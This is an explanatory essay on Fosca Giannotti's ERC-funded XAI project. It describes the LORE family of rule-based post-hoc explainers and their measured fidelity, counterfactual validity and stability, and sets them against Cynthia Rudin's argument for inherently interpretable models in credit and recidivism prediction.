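# Fosca Giannotti's ERC XAI project: the limits of post-hoc explanation and its relation to interpretability research

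## The project, its method LORE and the case for explaining existing models

XAI, short for "Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making", was a European research project on methods that explain the decisions of machine-learning models. The computer scientist Fosca Giannotti led it in Pisa, at Italy's National Research Council and the Scuola Normale Superiore. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the European Union, funded it through Advanced Grant 834756. The award was 2.5 million euros over five years, according to KDD Lab's *ERC Advanced Grant to Fosca Giannotti*. Work began in 2019, and the last reporting period ended on 30 September 2025. According to the final report, CORDIS's *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making* (CORDIS is the European Commission's database of the research it funds), the project produced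 about 150 publications and 14 doctoral theses. A follow-up grant, also listed on CORDIS, funds the application of ILLUME, a later explainer from the project, to pharmacology and cancer research. The kick-off for this work was on 21 May 2026, according to Scuola Normale Superiore's *(X)AI4Science ERC PoC XAI Project Kick-off* (2026).

CORDIS's *Justifying AI decision making*, the official summary of the grant, opens with a wealthy friend of Giannotti's who asked his bank for a credit card and got a very low limit. The teller could not explain it. The friend worked his way up to the bank's executives and learned that an algorithm had lowered his score. After a long investigation, he found out that this was because the former owner of his house had bad credit. Giannotti proposed to produce such explanations automatically. She planned to develop a language of logical rules for stating explanations,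 a way to find the reasons behind a single decision, and a way to merge many single explanations into a few general ones. The project would also include research on causal explanations, a platform for comparing methods, legal and ethical work, and case studies that prioritized health and fraud detection.

A *black box* is a model whose workings are hidden from the observer or too complicated for a person to follow, and the bank's algorithm could be hidden, too complicated, or both. An *inherently interpretable model*, which the project calls "interpretable by design", is built so that people can follow its computation. A *post-hoc explanation* is an explanation of a model that has already been trained. The project worked on both interpretable models and post-hoc explanations, but most of its best-known results are post-hoc. Most of those are also *model-agnostic*, meaning that they use only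 a model's inputs and outputs and so apply to any kind of model.

### How LORE builds an explanation

Guidotti, Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018) introduced LORE (LOcal Rule-based Explanations) in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, the year before the grant began. The final report still describes LORE as the core of the project's algorithms.

A model's decision boundary is the place in the space of possible cases where its answer flips, say from "deny" to "grant". The boundary may be arbitrarily complicated over the whole space, but LORE assumes that it is probably simple close to any one case, so a simple model can imitate it there. This simple model is called a *local surrogate*, and the synthetic cases it learns from are called the *neighbourhood*.

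Other explainers also work near a single case. LIME generates random variations of the case, fits a linear model to the black box's answers, and uses that model's weights as the explanation. SHAP uses game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the input features. Anchor builds one rule by adding conditions until the rule's estimated precision passes a threshold, 95% in the comparison with LORE. Guidotti and colleagues objected that LIME's random sampling takes no account of where the black box's answers change, so the linear model may learn from cases that show little of the boundary between those answers.

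LORE therefore breeds its neighbourhood with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure that imitates natural selection. Write x for the case under explanation, b for the black box, which returns one of two decisions, and z for a candidate neighbour. The algorithm runs twice, once to collect neighbours that get the same decision as x and once to collect neighbours that get the opposite one. Each run has its own fitness function:

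fitness₌(z) = I(b(z) = b(x)) + (1 − d(x, z)) − I(z = x)

fitness≠(z) = I(b(z) ≠ b(x)) + (1 − d(x, z)) − I(z = x)

I(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the first term adds a point for the wanted decision. In the second term, d is a distance between 0 and 1 that combines mismatches on categorical features (such as job) with the normalised numerical distance on the others (such as income). Nearby cases score higher on this term. The last term subtracts a point for an exact copy of x. Without it, a copy would score the maximum of 2 in the first run, and the search could not improve on its starting point.

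Suppose z is at a distance of 0.1 from x. It scores 1.9 if it gets the run's target decision and 0.9 if it gets the other one. The second run therefore favours cases that are as similar to x as possible but fall on the other side of the boundary, where examples are most useful for training a surrogate.

In the experiments, each run began with 500 copies of x and lasted ten generations. In every generation, the algorithm selects the fittest cases, swaps the values of two randomly chosen features between some pairs, and mutates some cases by drawing new values from the features' observed distributions. It needs no access to the black box's training data. The black box labels every candidate, and the two final populations together form a neighbourhood of 1,000 cases, roughly balanced between the two outcomes.

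LORE trains a decision tree on these cases. The tree puts each case through a series of questions until it reaches a leaf, which gives the decision. Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf is a list of conditions, so it can be read as a rule. The path that x follows gives the *factual rule*, which is the surrogate's reason for the decision. The *counterfactual rules* give conditions under which the surrogate predicts a different decision. To find them, LORE counts the conditions that x violates on each path to the opposite decision and keeps the paths with the fewest violations.

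Guidotti and colleagues illustrate this with a loan applicant who is 22 years old, works as a clerk and has an income of 800. The decision is "deny", and the applicant's path through the tree yields the factual rule:

age ≤ 25, job = clerk, income ≤ 900 → deny

Four other paths in the tree lead to "grant".

| Path to "grant" | Conditions the applicant violates | Count |
|---|---|---|
| age ≤ 25, job = clerk, income > 900 | income | 1 |
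| 17 < age ≤ 25, job = other | job | 1 |
| age > 25, income ≤ 1500, job = other | age, job | 2 |
| age > 25, income > 1500 | age, income | 2 |

LORE keeps the first two. (The paper prints "deny" as the outcome of both, a misprint for "grant".) LORE then turns each into a concrete counterfactual case by changing the applicant's details as little as possible. One case is the same clerk with an income just above 900, and the other is the same applicant with an income of 800 and a different job.

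The example also shows a weakness in counting violated conditions. A small raise and a change of occupation to "other" each count as one, although they take very different amounts of effort. Counting can also produce suggestions that nobody can follow. Another illustration uses data from COMPAS, a commercial score for defendants' risk of reoffending. The factual rule for a "high risk" label includes being African-American, and one of the counterfactuals is to be Native American instead. A defendant cannot act on that, though an auditor looking for discrimination would want to see it. Guidotti and colleagues note that the measure could take such limits into account, and a later version, LORE-SA, looks for changes that a person can act on.

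All of these rules come from the tree, and the black box need not follow any of them. How much they reveal about the black box depends on the surrogate's *fidelity*, which is how often its predictions match the black box's on a stated set of cases. Because the breeding uses random draws, two runs on the same applicant can also produce different neighbourhoods, and so different trees and rules. *Instability* is the extent to which explanations differ between such runs, or between very similar cases.

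### Images, time series and health records

The original LORE handles tables with one row per case and one column per feature. The project extended the method to other kinds of data, mostly by changing how it generates the neighbourhood.

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues proposed ABELE, a method for images, in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (2020). Altering pixels at random rarely gives a meaningful picture, so ABELE trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into an image. The genetic search and the decision tree work on the compressed lists, while the black box classifies the restored images. Because the tree's rules are then about numbers that people can't interpret, ABELE shows synthetic images that get the same label, others that get a different one, and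 a map of the areas that count for or against the label. *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling* (2023) applied ABELE to dermatology.

LASTS does something similar for time series, but its final step brings back readable rules. *Explaining Any Time Series Classifier* describes two decision trees. The first works on the compressed data and selects example series. The second then learns which short stretches a series must, or must not, contain to get its label.

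Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi (2020) developed a different fix for medical histories in *Doctor XAI*, which explains the predictions of Doctor AI, a neural network that forecasts the diagnoses at a patient's next visit from their past visits. In a plain encoding of diagnosis codes, a broken hand is as far from a broken wrist as it is from food poisoning. Doctor XAI measures distance along the branches of ICD-9, a standard hierarchy of diagnoses, where the two fractures are close together. It also uses this hierarchy to generate more meaningful synthetic patients, then flattens their histories into rows for training a decision tree.

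### Why explain a model that already exists

The group set out its general argument in two papers. One, *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues, 2018), separates two problems. In the first, a data scientist builds a model and wants an explanation to go with it. The second, harder problem is to explain somebody else's black box without access to its internals or training data.

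The case for post-hoc explanation is strongest for the second problem, because the opaque systems are already making decisions. The 2018 paper lists several examples. COMPAS is a trade secret, and journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, it rated black defendants as high risk twice as often as white ones. A study of 500,000 credit records found that the scores of the major American credit bureaus differed by at least fifty points for 29% of consumers, which can mean tens of thousands of dollars over the life of a mortgage. In the 1970s and 1980s a London medical school screened applicants with a program that marked down women and ethnic minorities, whom it identified by surname and place of birth. A defendant or a borrower cannot replace such a system with a clearer one, but they can use a reason for its decision if they get it while the decision can still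 be contested. A method that looks only at inputs and outputs can supply that reason whether the system is a neural network or an old hand-written program, which helps when the owner refuses to disclose how it works.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, adds some pressure to explain existing models because it entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions that significantly affect them. In *Meaningful Explanations of Black Box AI Decision Systems*, Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2019) argue that without a technology for explanation, this right will either remain a "dead letter" or outlaw many opaque systems.

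The group prefers rules because it thinks an explanation should be as close as possible to the language people reason in, which it takes to be logic. A rule gives the conditions that led to the refusal, and a counterfactual gives the conditions that would have led to a different decision. LIME's output is harder to interpret. In one credit case from the LORE paper, LIME gives the duration of the loan a weight of 0.11, which means that a longer duration would on average have moved the prediction by 0.11 towards the other class. Most borrowers would surely prefer the rule. Still, the preference for rules was the judgement of LORE's own developers, and their 2018 paper left experiments on human comprehension to future work.

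Pedreschi and colleagues also defend the assumption that boundaries are simple. If the boundary were complicated around every training case, they reason, the model would probably be overfitting, that is, memorising its training data, and would do badly on new cases. That seems right, but a good model could still have a complicated boundary around some cases. An applicant in one of those areas would still get a simple rule, and only a comparison of the surrogate with the black box could show that something is wrong.

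LORE also assumes that its user can query the black box without limit. Guidotti and colleagues say this certainly holds in a court case, or when a company stress-tests its own product. With two runs of 500 candidates over ten generations, a single explanation can take around 10,000 queries, which a bank can run overnight on its own model but a customer can't submit through a web form. The user must also know what the features are and which values they can take. *Open the Black Box* lists harder situations, in which only a fixed sample of past decisions is available or only some of the features are known. Giannotti's friend knew only some of the features. He could have varied his age, job and income without ever suspecting that the previous owner of his house mattered. Somebody inside the bank, with the full list of inputs, could have tested that feature too.

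So the argument works best for regulators, courts with the power to compel access, and owners who want to check their own systems. The customer benefits if one of them passes the explanation on. The argument concerns models already in use and does not settle whether a bank or a hospital should have chosen an opaque one.

### What health professionals did with the explanations

The project eventually showed explanations to the people meant to use them. For *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) recruited 31 healthcare providers through the online platform Prolific and analysed the answers of 28: 20 nurses, five doctors and three people in other health jobs. The study won an honourable mention at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction.

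Each participant read a patient's history and estimated, from 0 to 100%, the chance that the patient would soon have a heart attack, then gave a second estimate after seeing Doctor AI's suggestion. Everyone did this twice, with two comparable patients and in random order, seeing the suggestion once alone and once with an explanation from Doctor XAI. The explanation coloured the past conditions that had mattered to the prediction, marked absent conditions that would have changed it, and summarised both in writing.

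The main measure was the *weight of advice*, which is the size of the change between the two estimates divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. The advice was always 100%, since the researchers used only patients for whom Doctor AI had correctly predicted a heart attack. With the explanation, the median weight was 0.31, equivalent to a nurse moving from 40% to about 59%. Without it, the median was 0, so at least half of the participants did not change their estimate. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.002).

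The explanation made no significant difference to participants' confidence in their estimates (p = 0.869), their stated trust in the system (p = 0.881) or their intention to use it (p = 0.076), though with 28 people a modest effect could easily go unnoticed. More than half of the participants asked for an explanation when they had seen only the suggestion, and one nurse called the version without one "too simple in fact". But most were dissatisfied with the explanation they then got. One doctor had expected it to make the decision easier, but found that it made the decision lengthy and arduous.

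People followed the advice more when it came with an explanation, even though they did not much like the explanation. Panigutti and colleagues raise the possibility of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine, but their design cannot distinguish it from careful judgement. The advice was right every time, so participants who weighed the evidence and participants who simply gave in would both have improved their answers. No group saw the wrong conditions highlighted, so a false explanation might have moved the nurses just as far. Cabitza (2023) describes a related danger, the white-box paradox, in which a clear and reassuring explanation can mislead the person who reads it.

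The project's later accounts of its user research are more positive. Panigutti, Giannotti and Pedreschi (2023), in *Co-design of human-centered, explainable AI for clinical decision support*, report evidence that explanations increase users' trust. The 2022 results support this only if trust is measured by whether people follow advice rather than by what they say when asked. CORDIS credits the project with a validation on more than 200 health professionals and links that validation to the CHI award, but the award-winning paper analysed data from 28.

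## How faithful and how stable LORE's explanations are

An explanation from LORE can fail in at least three ways. The tree may predict a different decision from the black box. A counterfactual may change the tree's decision but not the black box's. And the tree may reach the same decisions as the black box using different features, so that an applicant reads about income when the black box relied on something else. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another, so each needs its own test. LORE's own developers ran most of these tests.

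### Does the tree agree with the black box?

In 2018, Guidotti and colleagues used three datasets: the COMPAS records, 1,000 German credit applications, and 48,842 census records labelled by whether the person earned more than $50,000. They trained three black boxes on 80% of each dataset: a random forest (many decision trees that vote), a neural network, and a support vector machine, which separates the two classes with a boundary. They then explained the black boxes' decisions on the other 20%.

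LORE's average fidelity was 0.993, where 1 means its decision tree agrees perfectly with the black-box model. This score is for the same neighbourhood of cases used to train the tree, which makes it less impressive. A decision tree can fit its training cases almost perfectly and still be wrong about new cases right next to them.

The applicant's own case is a better test, since the genetic search penalises exact copies of it. The tree matched the black box's decision on that case 96.2% of the time. In the other 3.8%, the factual rule explained a decision that the black box had not made. In *Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2022) removed this failure from LORE-SA by restarting the algorithm whenever the tree and the black box disagree on the case, which happened for 0.4% of cases.

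The 2018 tests also give some support to the idea that a decision boundary is simpler close up. For comparison, the team trained a single decision tree on all the test cases. Although it was tested on the same cases it had trained on, it matched the black box on 90.2% of the COMPAS cases and 88.0% of the German credit cases, compared with 94.2% and 92.5% for LORE. It was also much deeper on COMPAS, with twelve levels compared with an average of about five for LORE. LORE's gain of four or five percentage points is modest for thousands of extra queries per case, but its shorter rules are easier to read.

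LORE agreed with the black box more often than LIME did in six of the nine combinations of dataset and model, and LIME agreed more often in the other three. LORE did better on every random forest, with 94.1% against 82.6% on COMPAS, while LIME did better on two of the three neural networks, with 99.8% against 91.8% on the census data. LORE also had higher and steadier fidelity, but these scores are not directly comparable because each method was scored on its own neighbourhood, and LIME's was far more spread out.

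### Do the counterfactuals work on the black box?

When Guidotti and colleagues gave LORE's counterfactual cases to the black box, it returned the predicted decision only 58.8% of the time on average, so about four in ten of LORE's suggestions would have failed.

A likely reason is that LORE's minimal changes put the new case just past the tree's threshold. If the tree splits at an income of 900 and the black box switches at 950, the two agree on almost everyone, but an applicant who raises their income to 901 is still refused. Small errors in the tree's boundary can therefore make a counterfactual wrong while hardly affecting fidelity. The genetic search did help, as four simpler ways of choosing the neighbourhood scored between 0.349 and 0.501.

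LORE-SA gives each counterfactual case to the black box and withholds it if the decision does not change. This is a real improvement and takes only one extra query, but it checks only the concrete case, so other cases that satisfy the counterfactual rule may still fail. The 2022 tests also left out the measure that had produced the 0.588, so they don't show how often an applicant would be left without a working example.

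LORE-SA also changes counterfactuals by letting the user supply a list of constraints. A constraint can keep a feature such as sex fixed, or let one such as age change in only one direction. The algorithm discards any path through the tree that breaks a constraint. On the census data, the constraints cut the average number of counterfactual rules from 2.9 to 1.8 and raised the number of changes each required from 1.3 to 2.2.

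Whether the counterfactuals are actionable depends on the list of constraints. Guidotti and colleagues give the example of a 20-year-old African-American man whom a neural network trained on the COMPAS data labelled high risk. With age, race and sex fixed, the remaining counterfactuals required fewer prior arrests or more days between screening and arrest, neither of which he can change. The constraint language could have ruled out a fall in prior arrests, but nobody had added that constraint.

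### Counterfactuals that exploit a model's mistakes

A counterfactual can change the black box's decision and still be a poor guide to anything outside the model. Every classifier assigns classes even in regions where it saw no training data, so there may be a small pocket of "grant" inside a region of "deny" for no good reason. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual *justified* if a continuous path connects it to a training case that the model correctly puts in the same class, without crossing the decision boundary, and *unjustified* if there is no such path, as in an isolated pocket.

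To find such pockets, the team, from the Sorbonne and the insurer AXA, drew a sphere around a case, with a radius equal to the distance to the nearest correctly classified training case with a different label. They filled the sphere with random points, used the model to label them, and linked the points with that other label into chains of short steps. If no chain connected a point to a correctly classified training case with that label, they widened the search. They counted the point as unjustified if they never found a connection.

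Depending on the dataset and model, between 29% and 81% of cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby, which is a low bar. On a classic dataset of iris flowers, 41% of cases met it, but only 0.05% of the counterfactual points around them were unjustified. The results on ProPublica's recidivism data were more worrying, with 81% of cases affected and 27% of the nearby counterfactual points unjustified.

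Laugel and colleagues then ran three explainers on the cases where that share exceeded 25%. One was LORE, modified to return cases instead of rules. The other two, HCLS and Growing Spheres, search directly for a counterfactual case. The researchers made five comparisons on four datasets, using one dataset with two different models.

| Data and model | HCLS | Growing Spheres | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|
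| Iris, random forest | 63% | 63% | 70% |
| Half-moons (artificial), random forest | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Boston housing, support vector machine | 95% | 93% | 100% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 86% | 84% | 100% |
| Recidivism, random forest | 94% | 94% | 98% |

The percentages are the shares of counterfactuals that were justified. LORE matched or beat both other methods in every comparison. Laugel and colleagues suggest that this is because LORE minimises the number of changed features rather than the distance, so its counterfactuals can be further from the case and fall outside the small pockets close to it.

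LORE-SA's check on the black box cannot catch the remaining unjustified counterfactuals, because the black box really does change its decision for them. Only a comparison with the training data can reveal them, and LORE is meant for people who don't have those data. How much this matters depends on the user. A borrower who only wants the loan gets it whether or not the counterfactual is justified, but a doctor who takes the counterfactual as medical knowledge could be badly misled.

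### Does the tree use the same features?

It is hard to check whether LORE's explanations of a real black box are faithful, because nobody has the true explanation to compare them with. In 2021, Guidotti proposed building classifiers whose logic is fully known, treating them as black boxes, and checking whether the explainer recovers that logic.

Guidotti and colleagues used this method to test LORE-SA on 1,400 synthetic datasets. For 700 of them, the hidden classifier was a set of rules taken from a decision tree, and the correct explanation was the rule that applied to the case. For the other 700, it was a linear model, and the correct explanation came from the slope of the decision boundary at the point nearest the case. The datasets had between 2 and 128 features, some of them pure noise. The score combined the proportion of features in LORE-SA's explanation that were correct with the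 proportion of all the correct features that it included.

LORE-SA beat the other explainers on datasets with up to 16 features. With more features, it did about as well as LIME and SHAP on the rule-based classifiers and slightly worse on the linear ones. The COMPAS data in the same paper have 11 features, but German credit has 20 and FICO, another credit dataset, has 23. So credit scoring, the project's most frequent example, may lie outside the range where LORE-SA had an advantage.

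The test is also lenient because it checks only which features an explanation names, not the thresholds, so "income ≤ 900" and "income ≤ 9,000" would get the same score. Half of the hidden classifiers were made from decision trees, the kind of model LORE fits, although LORE's early lead on the linear classifiers suggests that this doesn't fully explain its success.

### Why explanations change, and what merging trees does

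LORE's genetic search uses random draws, so each run generates a different neighbourhood, and decision trees amplify the differences. A tree's first split depends on the data, and every later split depends on the first, so a few changed cases can change the whole rule.

The 2018 paper measured stability by explaining each case ten times and comparing the features in the ten rules using the Jaccard coefficient, the number of features two rules share divided by the number that appear in either. Two rules with five features each, four of them shared, score 4/6, or about 0.67. For neural networks and support vector machines, LORE's averages ranged from 0.69 to 0.87 and Anchor's from 0.32 to 0.79. LORE scored higher for every combination of dataset and model, though only by 0.71 to 0.70 on COMPAS with a support vector machine. Even so, an applicant who asked twice could easily get rules with partly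 different reasons.

LORE-SA generates five neighbourhoods, trains a tree on each, and combines the trees, because averages vary less than single results. A group of trees would normally vote on each case, but a vote gives no rule to read, so LORE-SA merges the trees instead. Suppose three of them switch from "deny" to "grant" at incomes of 900, 920 and 950. All three deny below 900, two deny between 900 and 920, two grant between 920 and 950, and all three grant above 950. The merged tree keeps the majority decision in each band and removes splits that no longer make a difference, which leaves a single threshold at 920. One unusual neighbourhood can no longer move the threshold very far.

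Guidotti and colleagues measured instability in two ways. Write e for a list of ones and zeros that marks which features appear in the explanation of case x. The first measure compares x with the five most similar real cases, xᵢ, and the second compares five runs on x itself:

instability between similar cases = max ‖eᵢ − e‖ / ‖xᵢ − x‖

instability between repeated runs = max ‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖

Both measures use the largest disagreement found. The first divides it by the distance between the cases, since a very different applicant should get a different explanation. The results below are averages over the paper's datasets and four kinds of black box. Lower instability is better, and the two columns use different scales. Precision is how often the black box gives the stated decision to neighbours that satisfy the factual rule.

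| Method | Instability, similar cases | Instability, repeated runs | Precision of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| LORE | 0.123 | 0.259 | 0.993 |
| LORE-SA | 0.073 | 0.107 | 0.772 |
| LORE-SA without merging | 0.083 | 0.107 | 0.998 |
| Anchor | 0.174 | 0.651 | 0.912 |
| LIME | 0.787 | 0.159 | – |
| SHAP | 0.608 | 0.017 | – |

LORE-SA was the most stable method between similar cases and more than halved LORE's instability between runs. SHAP was even more stable between runs, partly because the team gave it a single fixed reference case. A different reference case could have produced different explanations. MAPLE, an explainer that fits local linear models, scored a much worse 0.651 between similar cases and has no score for repeated runs because it involves no randomness, although the paper's text also lists it as more stable than LORE-SA.

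The version without merging labels each of the five neighbourhoods with its own tree, pools them, and trains one final tree on the result. It was almost as stable as the full method, so most of the improvement seems to come from using more neighbourhoods. Merging seems mainly to shorten the rules, from an average of 5.1 conditions to 4.0.

Merging may also make LORE-SA's rules much less reliable than LORE's. A precision of 0.772 means that the black box's prediction differs from the factual rule's for almost a quarter of the neighbours the rule covers. This is hard to reconcile with LORE-SA's reported fidelity of 0.992. Its rules covered 74% of the neighbourhood on average, and if they were wrong for 23% of that, the tree would be wrong on about 17% of all neighbours, not 0.8%. Averages don't multiply exactly, but the gap is large. An appendix also gives LORE-SA a precision of 0.96 or more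 on three of the same datasets, so one of the figures may be a mistake.

The extra neighbourhoods also take time. At the default settings, each of the five neighbourhoods needs two searches of 500 candidates over 20 generations. This adds up to around 100,000 queries, ten times as many as for LORE. An explanation took 316 seconds on average, but only 8 to 62 seconds for support vector machines on three datasets. The genetic search, which could run in parallel, took more than 90% of the time.

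### ILLUME replaces the neighbourhood

The group's later explainer, ILLUME, does not use synthetic neighbours. In *Explanations Go Linear*, Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025) blame randomly generated neighbourhoods for much of the instability, heavy computation and misleading behaviour of local surrogates, including LORE.

ILLUME trains one neural network, the meta-encoder, on a set of cases and the black box's decisions about them. For each case x, the network produces a table of weights, W(x), which combines the original features into a few new ones, z = W(x)x. The weights differ from case to case, but for any one case each new feature is a weighted sum of the original ones. A single simple model, either a logistic regression or a decision tree, then learns to predict the black box's decisions from the new features of all the cases. To reduce instability, training also penalises abrupt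 changes in the weights between nearby cases.

With logistic regression, the importance of an original feature j is:

importance of j = β₁Wⱼ₁(x) + β₂Wⱼ₂(x) + …

The β values are the regression's coefficients, which are the same for every applicant. Suppose they are 2 and −1. If income has weights of 0.3 and 0.1 in one applicant's new features, its importance is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. For another applicant, whose weights are both 0.1, its importance is 0.1. One global model can therefore give different local explanations.

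When the surrogate is a decision tree, ILLUME converts each condition on a new feature into limits on the original ones. For example, a rule may require z₁ ≤ 3 when an applicant's z₁ is 2. If each extra thousand of income adds 0.5 to z₁, income can rise by two thousand before the rule stops applying. This calculation holds the other features constant. If income and age both rose, each within its own limit, z₁ could still exceed 3, so the readable rule only approximates the surrogate's rule.

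If the surrogate disagrees with the black box about a case, ILLUME finds the nearest case that has the same black-box decision and on which the two agree, then adapts or borrows its explanation. Piaggesi and colleagues call this "perfect fidelity", but the procedure guarantees that result by construction, so it does not show that the borrowed reasons apply to the original case.

The ILLUME paper compares the rule-based version of ILLUME with Anchor and LORE (using LORE-SA's code) on 18 real datasets, with three widely used kinds of tree ensemble as black boxes. Robustness measures how similar the rules for neighbouring cases are. ILLUME scored 0.505, LORE 0.225 and Anchor 0.221. Faithfulness, as the paper defines it, measures whether cases with similar black-box outputs get similar explanations. ILLUME scored 0.658, Anchor 0.600 and LORE 0.500.

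LORE's low robustness seems at odds with LORE-SA's success in 2022, probably because the newer measure compares the thresholds in the rules as well as the features, and so picks up variation that the older one ignored. More surprisingly, a single ordinary decision tree for the whole dataset beat LORE on both scores, with 0.439 and 0.605. The tree has an unfair advantage on robustness, since neighbouring cases often end up in the same leaf and get the same rule. A simpler version of ILLUME, with the same weights for every case, beat the full version on robustness, with 0.672.

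ILLUME could also, in principle, suit an auditor who has a file of past decisions but no access to the system. It needs a dataset of cases with their decisions instead of LORE's thousands of queries, and it then produces feature weights in a fraction of a second.

Piaggesi and colleagues also ran a ground-truth test with Guidotti's synthetic classifiers, which showed that a surrogate can agree with a classifier on most cases even when its explanations bear little relation to the correct ones. They scored feature weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the explanation and the truth point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. With four features, all relevant, ILLUME's surrogate had an accuracy of 87.6% and its explanations scored 0.588. With 64 features, 48 of them irrelevant, the accuracy was still 73.3%, but the explanations scored only 0.077. LIME and SHAP scored lower,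 at 0.054 and 0.030.

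## Rudin's case for interpretable models, and explanations from interested parties

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that failures like ILLUME's, where a surrogate often makes the right prediction for the wrong reasons, are inherent in post-hoc explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that courts, banks and hospitals should use inherently interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. Her argument concerns both what an explanation of a black box can be and how little accuracy people lose by using an interpretable model instead.

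### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong." If an explanation matched the black box on every possible case, it would be a model that people can follow, and the owner could use it instead of the black box. If the black box is still needed, the explanation must differ from it somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the person reading it can't tell whether it is wrong in their case.

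This argument applies to an explanation of a whole model, but LORE's tree covers only cases similar to one applicant's. A tree could match the black box perfectly for those cases and be useless for everybody else, so the bank would still need the black box. The argument therefore doesn't rule out local surrogates, but the worry behind it still applies to them. An applicant who reads "income ≤ 900 → deny" can't tell how far the rule holds. In LORE's own tests, many counterfactuals failed despite near-perfect fidelity. A bank can catch such failures by querying its model, but an applicant has only the printed rule.

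An interpretable model can give the applicant a rule that looks much the same. Rudin describes a lender whose entire model is a list of grounds for refusal:

- a short credit history and at least one bad past account
- at least four bad past accounts
- at least one recent missed payment and a high share of accounts with missed payments

Even if the list had hundreds of entries, a refused applicant would only need to see one that applied to her. "At least four bad past accounts" is as short as a rule from LORE, but it is the lender's own rule, and the model refuses everyone who meets it.

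Rudin also doubts that counterfactuals are enough. The useful counterfactual is the one the applicant would find easiest to act on, but a lender doesn't know whether an applicant would rather pay off debt or look for a better-paid job. LORE-SA's constraints remove impossible changes but do not rank the possible ones by effort. An interpretable model doesn't account for the applicant's preferences either, but if the lender publishes it, applicants can work out the alternatives themselves.

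### COMPAS, ProPublica and race

Rudin thinks it is a more important problem that a surrogate can reproduce a model's decisions using different features. Most models of reoffending use age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the datasets she has worked with. A surrogate could therefore predict a model's output fairly well with the rule "high risk because black", even if the model never used race.

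Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake in 2016. Its journalists had defendants' records and COMPAS scores, but not the model that produced the scores. They fitted a linear model to these data, found that race still mattered after accounting for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. A linear model would then account for age and criminal history only roughly, and could wrongly attribute some of their effect to race.

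This objection does not show that COMPAS is unbiased. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, still describe its dependence on race as unclear. The objection also does not affect ProPublica's comparison of defendants who did not reoffend, which counts outcomes and uses no surrogate model.

LORE is less exposed to this error because it generates its own cases by changing features and querying the black box again, whereas ProPublica relied on real defendants, whose race, age and criminal record were already correlated. If the model ignores race, two synthetic defendants who differ only in race get the same decision, so the tree is unlikely to split on race. An accidental correlation could still survive, since the genetic search breeds new cases from successful ones. If an early success combined a different race with fewer arrests, its descendants could inherit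 both changes, and the tree might split on race instead of arrests. The fitness function reduces this risk by favouring cases close to the original, but doesn't eliminate it.

The rule that includes race in LORE's published COMPAS example may well be right, because the researchers had trained that black box themselves, with race among its inputs. The rule alone can't show whether the black box used race, but the researchers could test this directly by changing only the defendant's race and checking whether the decision changes. ProPublica couldn't do this with COMPAS. As Rudin points out, outsiders may be unable even to query a proprietary model.

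### How much accuracy a black box adds

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a model produced by CORELS, an algorithm she helped to develop. This is the whole model, and it applies the rules in order:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
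3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar rates of true and false positives and negatives. Anyone can also see that the first rule treats young men differently from young women, and can object to it.

CORELS looks for the list of rules with the lowest value of:

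share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The parameter λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If it is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if doing so cuts the error by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to check one by one, so CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out most of them. It found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

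A short model also reduces the chance of clerical mistakes. If 1% of entries contain a typing error, and errors are independent, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 entries will contain at least one. Rudin reports that such errors in COMPAS have sometimes determined bail decisions.

But COMPAS is a poor stand-in for a complicated model. Rudin herself notes that experts designed it without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and that people could probably understand it if its owner published it. It is a black box because it is secret, so the comparison shows that secrecy and 130 factors didn't improve accuracy in Broward County, but not that a neural network would have done no better. For that claim, Rudin relies on other studies, in which standard machine learning and interpretable methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

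Her evidence on credit is more direct. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an interpretable model that combined ten small scores into one. According to her slides, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, the model was 73.8% accurate, compared with 73% for the best black box. It won one of the competition's prizes.

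Rudin offers a general reason to expect such results. Many models are often about equally accurate on a finite dataset, and she calls these models the *Rashomon set*. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains some models that simpler ones can approximate well, so it may contain an interpretable one. This is a good reason to look for an interpretable model, but it doesn't guarantee finding one. Rudin only suspects that large Rashomon sets are common.

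Understanding a model can also help people improve it. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some of which went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding faults in the data and reprocessing it.

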